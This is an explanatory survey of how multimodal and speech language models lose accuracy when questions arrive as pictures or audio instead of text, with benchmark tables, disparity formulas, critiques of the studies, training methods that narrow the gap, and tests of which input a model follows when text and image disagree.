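The size and font of the type strongly affect the loss. At the resolution Liu and colleagues used, one point of type is one pixel, so a line of 9-point text is about nine pixels high. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 with 9-point text and 9.2 with Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. The loss was close to zero in large or ordinary type, and in some settings the model did slightly better with the picture.

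Much of the benchmark's text is hard to read. Liu and colleagues report that 562 of the 1,500 pictures use 9-point text and 479 use Brush Script, with 186 in both groups. In total, 855 pictures, or 57 percent, have text that is tiny, handwritten in style or both. Models like GLM would show much smaller losses on a benchmark in plain 32-point Arial, but some loss would remain for other models. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, the two models the team tested at a range of sizes, improved up to 32 or 48 points and still did worse than with typed questions.

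Better text recognition goes with a smaller loss, but the evidence for this covers only these two models. Qwen3-VL-8B scores higher than InternVL3.5-8B on two tests of reading text in images and loses less (6.7 points versus 9.1). Stronger evidence comes from a test in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a system that converts pictures of documents into text, transcribed each picture and the two models answered from the transcripts.

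| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Picture of the question | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 transcript | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Transcript by Tesseract, an older program | 33.2 | 35.4 |

The better program recovered more than half of Qwen's loss and nearly three quarters of InternVL's. The remaining two or three points must come from mistakes and lost formatting in the transcript, because a model given a transcript is still receiving text. Liu and colleagues' inference that typed text and pictures of text are not equivalent for these models therefore doesn't follow from those points. The comparison supports the simpler conclusion that most of the loss on this benchmark is a failure to read the text in the pictures.

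van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, removed reading failures from the start. They had 15 models transcribe each picture of a question and counted only the questions a model had transcribed perfectly. Some models still lost accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 percent on typed questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 77.0 percent on pictures of the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 79.4 to 50.5 on school mathematics problems. Others, such as InternVL3-14B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, did equally well in both forms on MMLU.

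The team also measured how often a model gave the same answer to a question presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. The rate ranged from 6.6 percent for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. Even when models transcribed a question correctly, resolution and text colour affected accuracy, but font did not. This fits the Brush Script result in VISTA-Bench if an unusual font mainly makes words harder to read.

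### Six pairings of context and options

SEAM and VISTA-Bench cover only text and images. *XModBench* adds sound. It has 10,220 questions, each in six versions, for a total of 61,320. Each question has a context and four options, and the versions cover every way to put the context in one modality and the options in another. The context might be a recording of a dog barking with four photos to choose from, or a photo of the dog with four written labels. Pictures include silent video. The questions cover recognition, spatial and temporal reasoning, language and general knowledge.

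| Context → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture → text | 88.6 | 76.3 | 95.6 |
| Text → picture | 79.8 | 59.6 | 91.8 |
| Sound → text | 71.0 | 62.0 | 92.4 |
| Text → sound | 64.4 | 55.4 | 91.1 |
| Picture → sound | 60.8 | 50.5 | 86.4 |
| Sound → picture | 58.9 | 48.0 | 91.5 |

To compare two modalities $X$ and $Y$, the benchmark's developers hold the third modality $Z$ fixed and replace $X$ with $Y$, once in the options and once in the context. Their disparity score is the sum of the two changes in accuracy:

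$$D(X,Y) = \left[\mathrm{Acc}(Z \to Y) - \mathrm{Acc}(Z \to X)\right] + \left[\mathrm{Acc}(Y \to Z) - \mathrm{Acc}(X \to Z)\right]$$

To compare text with sound, the paper uses pictures as the third modality. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 88.6 percent when it matches a picture to text and 60.8 when it matches a picture to sound, a loss of 27.8 points. It gets 79.8 when it matches text to a picture and 58.9 when it matches sound to a picture, a loss of 20.9. Together, the losses give a score of −48.7, which the paper rounds to −49. The other two comparisons use the same calculation, and the row for people gives a benchmark for each.

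| Replacement | Change in options | Change in context | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sum | People, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text by sound | −27.8 | −20.9 | −48.7 | −9.5 |
| Picture by sound | −15.4 | −17.6 | −33.0 | −3.9 |
| Text by picture | −12.1 | −3.6 | −15.7 | −5.6 |

Each score is the sum of two losses, so Gemini's score of −49 for text against sound means that it loses about 24 points on average when sound replaces text. It loses about 17 when sound replaces a picture and about 8 when a picture replaces text. Only two of the three scores are independent, because the score for text against sound always equals the sum of the other two (33.0 + 15.7 = 48.7).

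The same replacements lower people's scores too, but by far less, and people average 91.5 percent overall against Gemini's 70.6. This shows that the recordings and pictures contain enough information to answer most questions.

The loss from sound also varies by subject. The text-against-sound score is −21 for temporal reasoning, −22 for general knowledge, −34 for language, −65 for recognition and −101 for spatial reasoning. In the spatial questions, the model has to tell from a recording where a sound comes from or which way it moves, and Gemini scores between 30 and 41 percent on every version that involves sound. Some of this weakness may arise before the recording reaches the model. For example, software that mixes a stereo recording down to one channel deletes the difference between left and right. The average of −49 thus combines a severe weakness in locating sounds with a much milder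 one in naming a singer or a film.

Models' scores also change when the context and options swap formats, which the paper calls directional imbalance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 88.6 percent with a picture as context and text as options, but 79.8 percent with the two reversed, a difference of 8.8 points. The paper's prose describes a drop in the opposite direction, but its table shows higher scores with text options. Qwen2.5-Omni also does better with text options, by 16.7 points. With sound and text, both models do 6.6 points better when the options are text. With sound and pictures, swapping them makes a difference of only 2 or 3 points.

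Part of this is probably due to how much the model has to take in, since matching a label to one of four pictures involves four pictures, while matching a picture to one of four labels involves only one. People also found text options easier than picture options, by 3.8 points, and when the context was a picture, they found four recordings the hardest options.

*XModBench* offers a different explanation, based on interleaved training data, meaning documents and conversations in which several modalities alternate. Qwen2.5-Omni and the Gemini 2.5 models were trained on a great deal of it and show little difference between the two sound–picture pairings. The paper contrasts them with VideoLLaMA 2, which was trained on few interleaved examples of sound and video.

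The table gives this conjecture only weak support. VideoLLaMA 2 scores 26.0 and 25.2 percent on the two sound–picture pairings, which is more symmetric than Gemini's results only because it performs at about chance on both. It also performs at about chance whenever the options are anything other than text. Its low scores could come from a lack of interleaved data or from a lack of practice with several clips at once. Qwen2.5-Omni, which was trained on interleaved data, still has a 16.7-point imbalance between pictures and text.

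A better comparison is between Qwen2.5-Omni and EchoInk-R1, which another team made by training Qwen further on a dataset that was not interleaved. EchoInk's text-against-sound score is −42.7, and Qwen's is −37.4. EchoInk's imbalance between sound and text is 8.2 points, compared with 6.6 for Qwen, and the two models have the same imbalance between pictures and text. The differences are in the direction the conjecture predicts, but they are small, and the additional training differed from Qwen's in other ways.

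### Frontier models of 2026

Two tests that closely match content across formats include frontier models from the first half of 2026. VISTA-Bench covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 1,516 MMLU questions, replacing words that name something visible, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with generated pictures. The rest of each sentence stayed in text. Each question contains 4.6 pictures on average.

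*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on hard chemistry problems, with the original figures or with a written description of each. The team wrote the descriptions to include what a competent reader would extract from the figures, so this is closer to a substitution test, and some of the advantage of text may come from that selection of details. The scores are the share of the available marks for solving a whole problem in one go.

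| Model | Test by | Text | With pictures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Liu and colleagues | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hua and colleagues | 97.6 | 91.4 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Hua and colleagues | 97.2 | 88.7 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hua and colleagues | 98.4 | 92.6 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Guo and colleagues | 61.5 | 53.8 | 7.7 |
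| GPT-5.6 Sol | Guo and colleagues | 29.8 | 23.2 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Guo and colleagues | 46.5 | 48.5 | −2.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | Guo and colleagues | 33.4 | 33.8 | −0.4 |

The gap is smaller than it was for most 2024 models, but some newer models still have one. Gemini 3.1 Pro loses far less than GPT-5.2 on VISTA-Bench, but slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 in TokenSwap. Three open models beat GPT-5.2 on VISTA-Bench's typed questions, which is surprising for a frontier model that reasons at length, so its large loss on that benchmark may partly reflect its settings.

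On the chemistry problems, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, like Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 7 points lower with the figures than with the descriptions, while MiniMax M3 scored about a point higher. The gap reversed for Opus 5 when the team gave it each part of a problem separately, along with the correct result of the previous part. It then scored 64.9 with the figures and 61.7 with the descriptions.

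In a control that connects their test to VISTA-Bench, Hua and colleagues replaced pictures of things with pictures of words, such as the words "gas tank" instead of a gas tank. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.4 percent on plain text, 97.6 with pictures of words and 92.6 with pictures of things. For seven of the nine models, most of the loss came between pictures of words and pictures of things. The other two, the weak models InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, already lost almost everything on pictures of words. Adding blank white pictures to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the extra image tokens alone did not cause the loss.

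### What still differs when the content matches

A picture of a thing rarely carries exactly the same information as a word. In the human check for TokenSwap, two annotators chose the intended concept from four options for 92.0 and 89.2 percent of the pictures. At that rate, with 4.6 pictures per question, a person would misidentify at least one picture in more than a third of the questions, although the surrounding sentence would often make the meaning clear. SEAM comes much closer to equal content, but the chess notation FEN records whether a player may still castle, and a picture of the board does not. Tang and colleagues estimate that this matters in very few questions.

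XModBench matches the versions of a question more closely in meaning than in difficulty. Its text version of a barking dog is the phrase "dog barking", so a model given the text doesn't have to recognise the sound. Comparing two such phrases would be trivial, and the disparity scores partly measure how hard it is to name a sound.

The way researchers choose questions can also favour text. To build TokenSwap, Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly both as plain text and with captions in place of the pictures. They dropped any that it still got right with the key words deleted. No step required it to answer correctly from the pictures themselves, so the remaining questions are ones it can answer from text but may not be able to answer from pictures. They left Gemini 2.0 Flash out of the results and rebuilt the set with GPT-5-mini as the filter. The ranking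 of nine models did not change, but Gemini 3 Flash's loss rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of any gap.

Researchers also choose how to render the pictures. In VISTA-Bench, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy ranged from 49.1 to 52.1 percent when only the width or margins of the pictures changed. SEAM's pictures are all 400 pixels square, so the team padded the long, thin lines of sheet music with white space. That leaves few pixels for each note, which could explain some of the very low music scores. However, changes in resolution moved SEAM results by no more than 1.6 points.

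Familiarity is harder to rule out. Public exams such as MMLU have been on the web as text for years, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. van Sprang and colleagues tested this with freshly generated systems of equations, which no model could have seen. Of their 15 models, 12 did better with typed questions than with pictures on MMLU, and 9 did on the new equations. Phi-4, which was 15.6 points better with text on MMLU, was 4 points better with pictures on the equations. Text kept its advantage in most models, so memorised questions are not the whole explanation, but they may well inflate the gap on older benchmarks. The same problem applies to notation. If a model has read millions of chess positions in FEN but seen few pictures of sheet music, its gap will reflect its training data as much as the form of the input.

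Models may also reason less when a question is shown as a picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models write much shorter answers to pictures of a question than to the typed question and skip the step-by-step calculation. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), every model tested scored lower on 500 mathematics problems when they were shown as pictures, as one would expect if the models calculated less. In TokenSwap, models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

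Adding more pictures can widen the gap between a model's accuracy on text and on images. *TwinICL* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on tasks in paired text and image versions. When the researchers added more unlabelled example pictures, GPT-5.4's accuracy on images fell and its gap widened on four of five tasks, while its accuracy on text stayed perfect. Qwen's gap did not widen in the same way. The paper treats the gap as the combined result of reading each image, keeping several images apart, working out the task and carrying it out.

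If the gap were a single property of a model, different tests would rank models by gap size in the same order. Hua and colleagues compared results for the eight models that their benchmark shares with SEAM. Accuracy on the two benchmarks correlated strongly (0.81 for text and 0.91 for images), but the gaps did not (−0.03). InternVL2.5-8B scored 37.4 points lower with images than with text in TokenSwap, but 1.3 points higher in SEAM. However, it and Qwen2.5-VL-7B score so close to guessing in SEAM that no large gap could have appeared there, so these eight models are not enough for a firm conclusion. GPT-4o, which scores well above guessing on both benchmarks, had a gap of 22.0 points in one and 15.3 in the other.

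## Spoken questions against written ones

A transcript preserves everything needed to answer most spoken questions, so any accuracy gap between the spoken and written versions should come from how the model processes sound. However, the largest reported gaps come from tests that change much more than the form of the question.

### Voice assistants and text models

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, built a benchmark called VERA by converting written questions to speech. It has 2,931 questions in five tracks:

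- Math: 115 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.
- Web: 1,107 questions from BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find information online.
- Science: 161 graduate-level questions from GPQA Diamond.
- Context: 548 questions about texts of up to 100,000 characters.
- Factual: 1,000 short general-knowledge questions from SimpleQA.

Language models did most of the conversion from written questions to spoken ones. One screened about 22,000 written questions and dropped those that need a diagram or have too many details for a listener to remember. Another rewrote the rest for speaking, so that "≥" became "greater than or equal to", and a third checked that the reasoning was intact. A speech synthesiser then produced the recordings.

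The team tested 12 voice systems on the recordings and several text models on typed questions. The table shows percent accuracy for four of them and the average number of seconds before each began to respond.

| System | Math | Web | Science | Context | Factual | Average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 6.1 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| LiveAnswer (voice, cascade) | 59.1 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 0.2 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 10.5 |
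| GPT-4o (text) | 10.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 12.2 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, low effort (text) | 74.8 | 12.3 | 42.2 | 80.8 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 4.5 |

Lin and colleagues report an average drop of 40.4 points from text to voice, measured between two OpenAI models, the text model GPT-5 and the voice model GPT-realtime. The drop in mathematics is 68.7 points. GPT-5 solved about 86 of the 115 problems and GPT-realtime about 7.

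GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models, and most of the drop between them also appears between two text models. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5 and starts answering after about a second, averaged 16.5 percent on typed questions, 35.2 points below GPT-5 and only 5.2 above GPT-realtime. It solved about 12 of the mathematics problems.

In the Context track too, sound can hardly be the main cause of the gap. Every system receives the long text in writing, and only a question of about four seconds is spoken. GPT-realtime still scored 71.5 points below GPT-5, a bigger drop than in mathematics.

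Lin and colleagues describe VERA as a diagnosis of current systems, not a controlled experiment. They chose not to test the voice models on typed questions, which would have isolated the effect of speech, because, they argue, these models favour quick replies whatever the input.

One proposed explanation for the gap is the demands of live conversation. A text model can work through a problem and discard a bad start before it shows an answer, while a voice assistant has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has already said.

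LiveAnswer, a cascade built to test this idea, gives it some support. It transcribes the spoken question, GPT-5 works on the answer, and a smaller model, Llama 3.3 70B, turns GPT-5's reasoning into speech. LiveAnswer solved 59.1 percent of the mathematics problems, recovering 53 points of the 68.7-point gap even though the questions were still spoken.

Lin and colleagues focus more on the remaining 15.7-point gap, most of which they attribute to the narrating model. It introduced contradictions when it retold GPT-5's reasoning, and it failed almost completely on the Context track, where the exact wording matters. These errors arose in speaking the answer, so they are little evidence of how well models process spoken input.

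The researchers also tested whether more time helps a voice model. A "thinking" mode raised the delay of the open model Audio Flamingo 3 from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, and its accuracy went from 1.7 to 1.5 percent. They conclude that thinking time doesn't help, but a model that gets fewer than 2 questions in 100 right may be too weak to benefit from it.

### Speech models and their own backbones

A fairer comparison is between a speech model and the text model it was built on. Cui and colleagues measured the accuracy gap for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by subtracting its accuracy on spoken questions from the accuracy of its backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same questions in writing.

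On six ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, covering subjects like school science and everyday common sense, Qwen2.5-Omni scored an average of 3.1 points lower on spoken questions than on written ones. A cascade of Whisper and the same backbone, which loses points only through transcription errors, lost 4.3. Older speech models lost far more, with GLM-4-Voice dropping 28.4 points and Qwen2-Audio 21.2.

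A small average gap can hide large differences between tests. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the gap ranged from 9.6 points on MMSU, a set of spoken exam questions, to −4.8 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the speech model beat its backbone. Developers keep training speech models after adding speech, so the gap also includes the effect of any skills the backbone gained or lost in that training.

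Cui and colleagues then moved to mathematics, with questions at three school levels.

| Level | Backbone, typed | Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 82.1 | 74.3 | 7.9 |
| High school | 81.3 | 62.6 | 18.7 |
| College | 80.4 | 47.8 | 32.6 |
| Average | 81.3 | 61.6 | 19.7 |

The backbone does about equally well at all three levels, so the questions don't get much harder for a text model. The gap widens because accuracy on speech falls. Kimi-Audio-7B, another speech model with the same backbone, shows the same pattern, with gaps of 16.1, 21.6 and 50.0 points.

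Small errors that add up over a chain of reasoning would produce this pattern. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to go back to the question for a number or a condition at many of them. Let $q_t$ be the chance that a step goes right when the question is text, $q_s$ the chance when it is speech, and $n$ the number of steps. If every step has to go right, the gap is

$$G = q_t^{\,n} - q_s^{\,n}.$$

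Suppose per-step accuracy is $q_t = 0.999$ on text and $q_s = 0.98$ on speech. The gap in overall accuracy is 3.8 points after two steps, 17.3 after ten and 31.3 after twenty, while accuracy on text stays above 98 percent. A weakness too small to notice on simple questions can therefore cause frequent errors in long calculations.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, propose a similar mechanism inside the network. They suggest that small differences between the hidden states for speech and text grow from layer to layer, and that one wrong word in a long answer can lead to further errors.

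Another possibility is that models reason less when a question is spoken, as *Reading, Not Thinking* found for pictures of questions. A result from Wang and colleagues fits this. When they told Phi-4-MM, an internal Microsoft speech model with 7 billion parameters, to reason step by step, its accuracy on spoken questions rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while its accuracy on typed questions hardly changed (78.1 to 78.5). The gap nearly halved, which would be surprising if every extra step hurt accuracy on spoken questions. A model may still lose some accuracy by skipping steps and some by getting them wrong.

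The mathematics test has two weaknesses. Cui and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, which could cut off a long solution. Formulas are also ambiguous when read aloud, since "x plus one over two" can mean $(x+1)/2$ or $x + 1/2$. College questions probably have more formulas of this kind, and a model can't tell which formula is meant if the recording doesn't distinguish them.

### Testing for a hidden transcript

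If a speech model converts sound into something like text internally, it should behave like a cascade. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* tests this, and its main prediction is that on tasks where the words are enough, such as sorting news stories by topic, a speech model and a cascade should give the same answer to each question, including the same wrong answers.

The comparison needs the same backbone on both sides, because two language models disagree about many questions even in writing. The study therefore paired Whisper with the backbone of each open speech model: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for the public version of Phi-4-Multimodal. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

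$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two systems agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Zero means no more agreement than chance and one means complete agreement.

Agreement between Ultravox and its matched cascade was 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on whether a film review is positive. With a different backbone in the cascade, agreement on the common-sense questions was only 0.65, so a comparison without matched backbones would have understated how much Ultravox behaves like a cascade. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own cascade, with scores between 0.54 and 0.85.

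When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In 81 percent of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the backbone had misjudged the story. Some shared errors came from the sound. Both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

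Next, the study looked for words in the models' hidden states with the logit lens, which takes a middle layer's hidden state and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into a word. In Ultravox's early layers this gave almost no words from the recording. In the last layer tested, 34 percent of the decoded tokens appeared in the true transcript, often as a loose version of it, so that a passage about the House of Commons on April 27th, 1992 came out as "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23 percent, with fragments in several languages.

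The study tested whether these words were enough to answer the questions by giving Ultravox's decoded text to a separate copy of its backbone. On news topics, the copy scored 88.1 percent and Ultravox 86.7. On film reviews, the copy scored 51.3 percent, about the same as guessing, while Ultravox scored 84.2. A few words like "football" are enough to identify a news topic, but losing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. Ultravox must therefore use information that the logit lens doesn't turn into readable words.

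The last step erased text information from the hidden states, which, as described earlier, brought both models' scores close to zero. The paper presents this as proof that the models need their internal text. Removing the same number of random directions as a control lowered Ultravox's score by only 4.0 points on news topics and 1.5 on film reviews, but by 11.8 on common-sense questions.

However, the score of 0.0 is suspicious. Film reviews have only two labels, so a model that had lost the content of the recording and was guessing would score about 50 percent. This score means the model had stopped producing usable answers. The eraser acted at nine layers on every pass, including those in which the model wrote its reply, so it may have damaged the model's ability to write words at all. The evidence from matched errors is stronger because it comes from models working normally.

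The study also mixed the chatter of several people into the recordings, at volumes up to that of the speaker. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.4 to 80.2 percent on film reviews, while a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.6 points. Gemini led by 2.0 points in quiet recordings but trailed by 5.6 in noisy ones. Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio probably explains its robustness.

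### Two ways to shrink the gap

Wang and colleagues left the input alone and changed how the model reasons about it. Their method, TARS, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. For each question the model writes eight answers, four to the typed version and four to the spoken one. The reward for an answer to a spoken question is

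$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{rep}} + R_{\text{beh}}.$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for the right format. Answers to typed questions receive only these two terms. For spoken questions, $R_{\text{rep}}$ measures how similar the hidden states are, layer by layer, to those from a correct answer to the typed question, and $R_{\text{beh}}$ measures how close the two answers are in meaning. Training compares each answer with the average for its own modality, because answers to speech would otherwise nearly always be rated worse than answers to text.

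Training on 9,953 questions raised Phi-4-MM's average accuracy on two spoken benchmarks from 63.23 to 79.80 percent. That is slightly higher than the 79.44 percent its text backbone scored on typed questions, and Wang and colleagues describe this as full recovery. But the same training also raised the model's accuracy on typed questions from 78.39 to 83.82 percent, so a gap of 4.0 points remained between spoken and typed questions, down from 15.2.

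Training on text alone produced most of the improvement. In a comparison that extracted answers from the model's output slightly differently, Phi-4-MM had these scores:

| Training | Spoken | Typed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 78.1 | 14.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on typed questions only | 76.9 | 83.8 | 6.9 |
| TARS | 79.6 | 83.6 | 4.0 |

Reinforcement learning without any recordings gave 13.7 of the 16.4 points that TARS gained on speech, and rewards for matching text behaviour added the other 2.7. Phi-4-MM's transcription error rate stayed at about 4.2 percent throughout, so the model didn't get better at recognising words. This suggests that much of the original gap came from how it reasoned once it had the question.

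The benchmarks use synthetic speech, whereas SD-QA has real people asking open-ended questions in various accents. On SD-QA, TARS raised accuracy by 2.5 points on both speech and text, leaving the gap between them at 2.35 points.

Cui and colleagues instead changed the input, using the transcript-plus-vector model described earlier, TextPro-SLM. To keep the backbone's abilities, they trained TextPro-SLM to reproduce the original text model's answers to transcripts of spoken questions. They also trained it to recognise emotion, age, gender and accent. Training used about 1,000 hours of audio for the backbone and a similar amount for the speech encoder.

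The 7-billion-parameter version of TextPro-SLM had an average gap between written and spoken questions of 0.7 points on the six ordinary benchmarks, compared with 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which has the same backbone. The gap in mathematics was 5.0 points for TextPro-SLM and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni, and at college level it was 10.9 and 32.6. Both models work from the same recordings, so spoken formulas probably explain at most a third of Qwen2.5-Omni's loss at college level.

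Most of the gain on the ordinary benchmarks seems to come from giving the backbone text. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 3.6 points when it answered from the same encoder's transcripts. Training on the text model's answers reduced the gap to 0.7, while training on the voice tasks alone increased it to 13.3. Cui and colleagues do not report a plain cascade for the mathematics questions, where it would have been most useful.

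TextPro-SLM also averaged 64.8 percent on questions about the speaker, against 58.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Most of the lead came from guessing age (64.9 against 44.8), while the two models were about equal on gender and accent. One vector for a whole question was evidently enough to match a model that receives the full sound on these tasks, but the tasks don't test whether it can capture a change of tone in the middle of a sentence.

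### Voice models of late 2026

Commercial voice models have improved a great deal since VERA. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tracks them with 1,000 spoken puzzles taken from a written benchmark. *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced the set. One type of puzzle requires counting the fruits in a list, and another requires working out whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point.

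The firm also runs a version of τ-Voice, in which a voice model acts as a customer service agent. The model talks to a simulated caller and has to change a booking or fix a bill in a database (*Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*). The table shows percent scores from the firm's *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in early December 2026. Google had launched Gemini 4 Live on December 2 (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*).

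| Voice model | Spoken puzzles | Service calls | Seconds to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (high) | 99.5 | 82.8 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Live (high) | 98.3 | 75.0 | 0.39 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 90.1 | 74.5 | 1.34 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5 | 71.6 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 97.7 | 68.6 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7 | 30.1 | 1.18 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high effort | 96.6 | 39.8 | 1.14 |
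| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal effort | 71.8 | 30.8 | 1.12 |

There is almost no gap left to measure for the best models on the puzzles, since the top score, from Ming-3.0-audio-flash, is 99.8 percent. But the puzzles are much easier than VERA's questions, and three of the four types have only two possible answers, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that a voice model can solve competition mathematics. GPT Realtime from August 2025, apparently the version in VERA, scores 83.3 percent on the puzzles and 11.3 percent on VERA.

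The rows that show the same model with different amounts of reasoning support the main objection to VERA's comparison. GPT-Realtime-2 gains 24.8 points on the puzzles when it reasons more about the same spoken questions. Gemini 3.8 Live more than doubles its score on service calls with extended thinking. These gains don't come from the form of the input, so any test that compares a fast voice model with a slow text model will include differences of this size that have nothing to do with speech or text.

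Developers have found ways to let voice models reason without a long silence. GPT-Realtime-2 can start with a phrase like "let me check that" while it reasons, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. GPT-Live-1 separates conversation from reasoning, with one model talking while a text model does the harder work in the background. Lin and colleagues had recommended this kind of separation in 2025, and The Batch, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, considers it the more important part of GPT-Live-1's design. GPT-Live-1 completes 74.5 percent of the service calls with GPT-6 Astra in the background at medium effort, and 59.3 percent with the smaller Sol model at low effort.

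Service calls are harder to compare with text. The best evidence comes from *τ-voice*, by Sierra, the company that designed the test, because voice and text agents get the same 278 tasks, tools and scoring. The best text models completed about 85 percent of the tasks. The best voice model completed 30 percent in August 2025 and 67 percent in April 2026, which narrowed the gap from about 55 points to 18. One xAI model, which reasons before it speaks, accounted for 29 of the 37 points of improvement.

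Phonic's 82.8 percent in December can't be compared with that 85, because Artificial Analysis uses a newer version of the test with different tasks and a different simulated caller. The 18-point gap in April doesn't measure the effect of speech alone either, because Sierra's voice agents had to deal with street noise, strong accents, poor phone lines and interruptions that the text agents didn't face. Sierra has not yet published results for a cascade on the same calls, which would show how much of the gap remains when a text model does the reasoning.

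## Which input wins when they disagree

The tests described so far present content in one form and measure how well a model answers from it. A conflict test gives the model inputs that disagree, such as a photo of a red square and a sentence calling the square blue, and records which one the answer follows. Even a model that reads both inputs perfectly has to give one answer, so the result measures which input determines the answer, not how well the model reads either.

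This holds only if the model can answer from each input alone. A model that can't make out the photo will give the sentence's answer, and its high text preference will reflect a gap in accuracy between the two inputs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, controlled for this with MC², a set of 2,000 images that each come with a contradicting passage. They kept only pairs that weak models could answer from either input alone, and every model they then tested scored above 95 percent on each input by itself.

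Most of the 20 open models tested still followed the text. When LLaVA-1.5-7B followed one of the two inputs, it followed the image only 13.4 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 tended to follow the image. In all five model families compared by size, larger models followed the image more often than smaller ones.

### A wrong text beside an image

The best-known evidence for text preference comes from *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten vision-language models (models that accept text and images) on 5,500 questions about photos, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. The study asked each question three times, with a different text beside the image each time: a matching text that supports the right answer, a corrupted text that supports a wrong one, and an irrelevant text from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote most of the matching and corrupted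 texts. An instruction warned the models that the text might contain errors.

To measure text preference, the team first collected each model's answer from the image alone and its answer from the text alone, and kept the questions on which the two differed. The text preference ratio is then

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

where $p_{\text{txt}}$ is the share of these questions on which the model, given both inputs, repeats its answer from the text, and $p_{\text{img}}$ is the share on which it repeats its answer from the image. The table shows results with corrupted text, in percent.

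| Model | Photos: accuracy from image | Photos: accuracy with corrupted text | TPR, photos | TPR, documents | TPR, maths | TPR, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
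| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |

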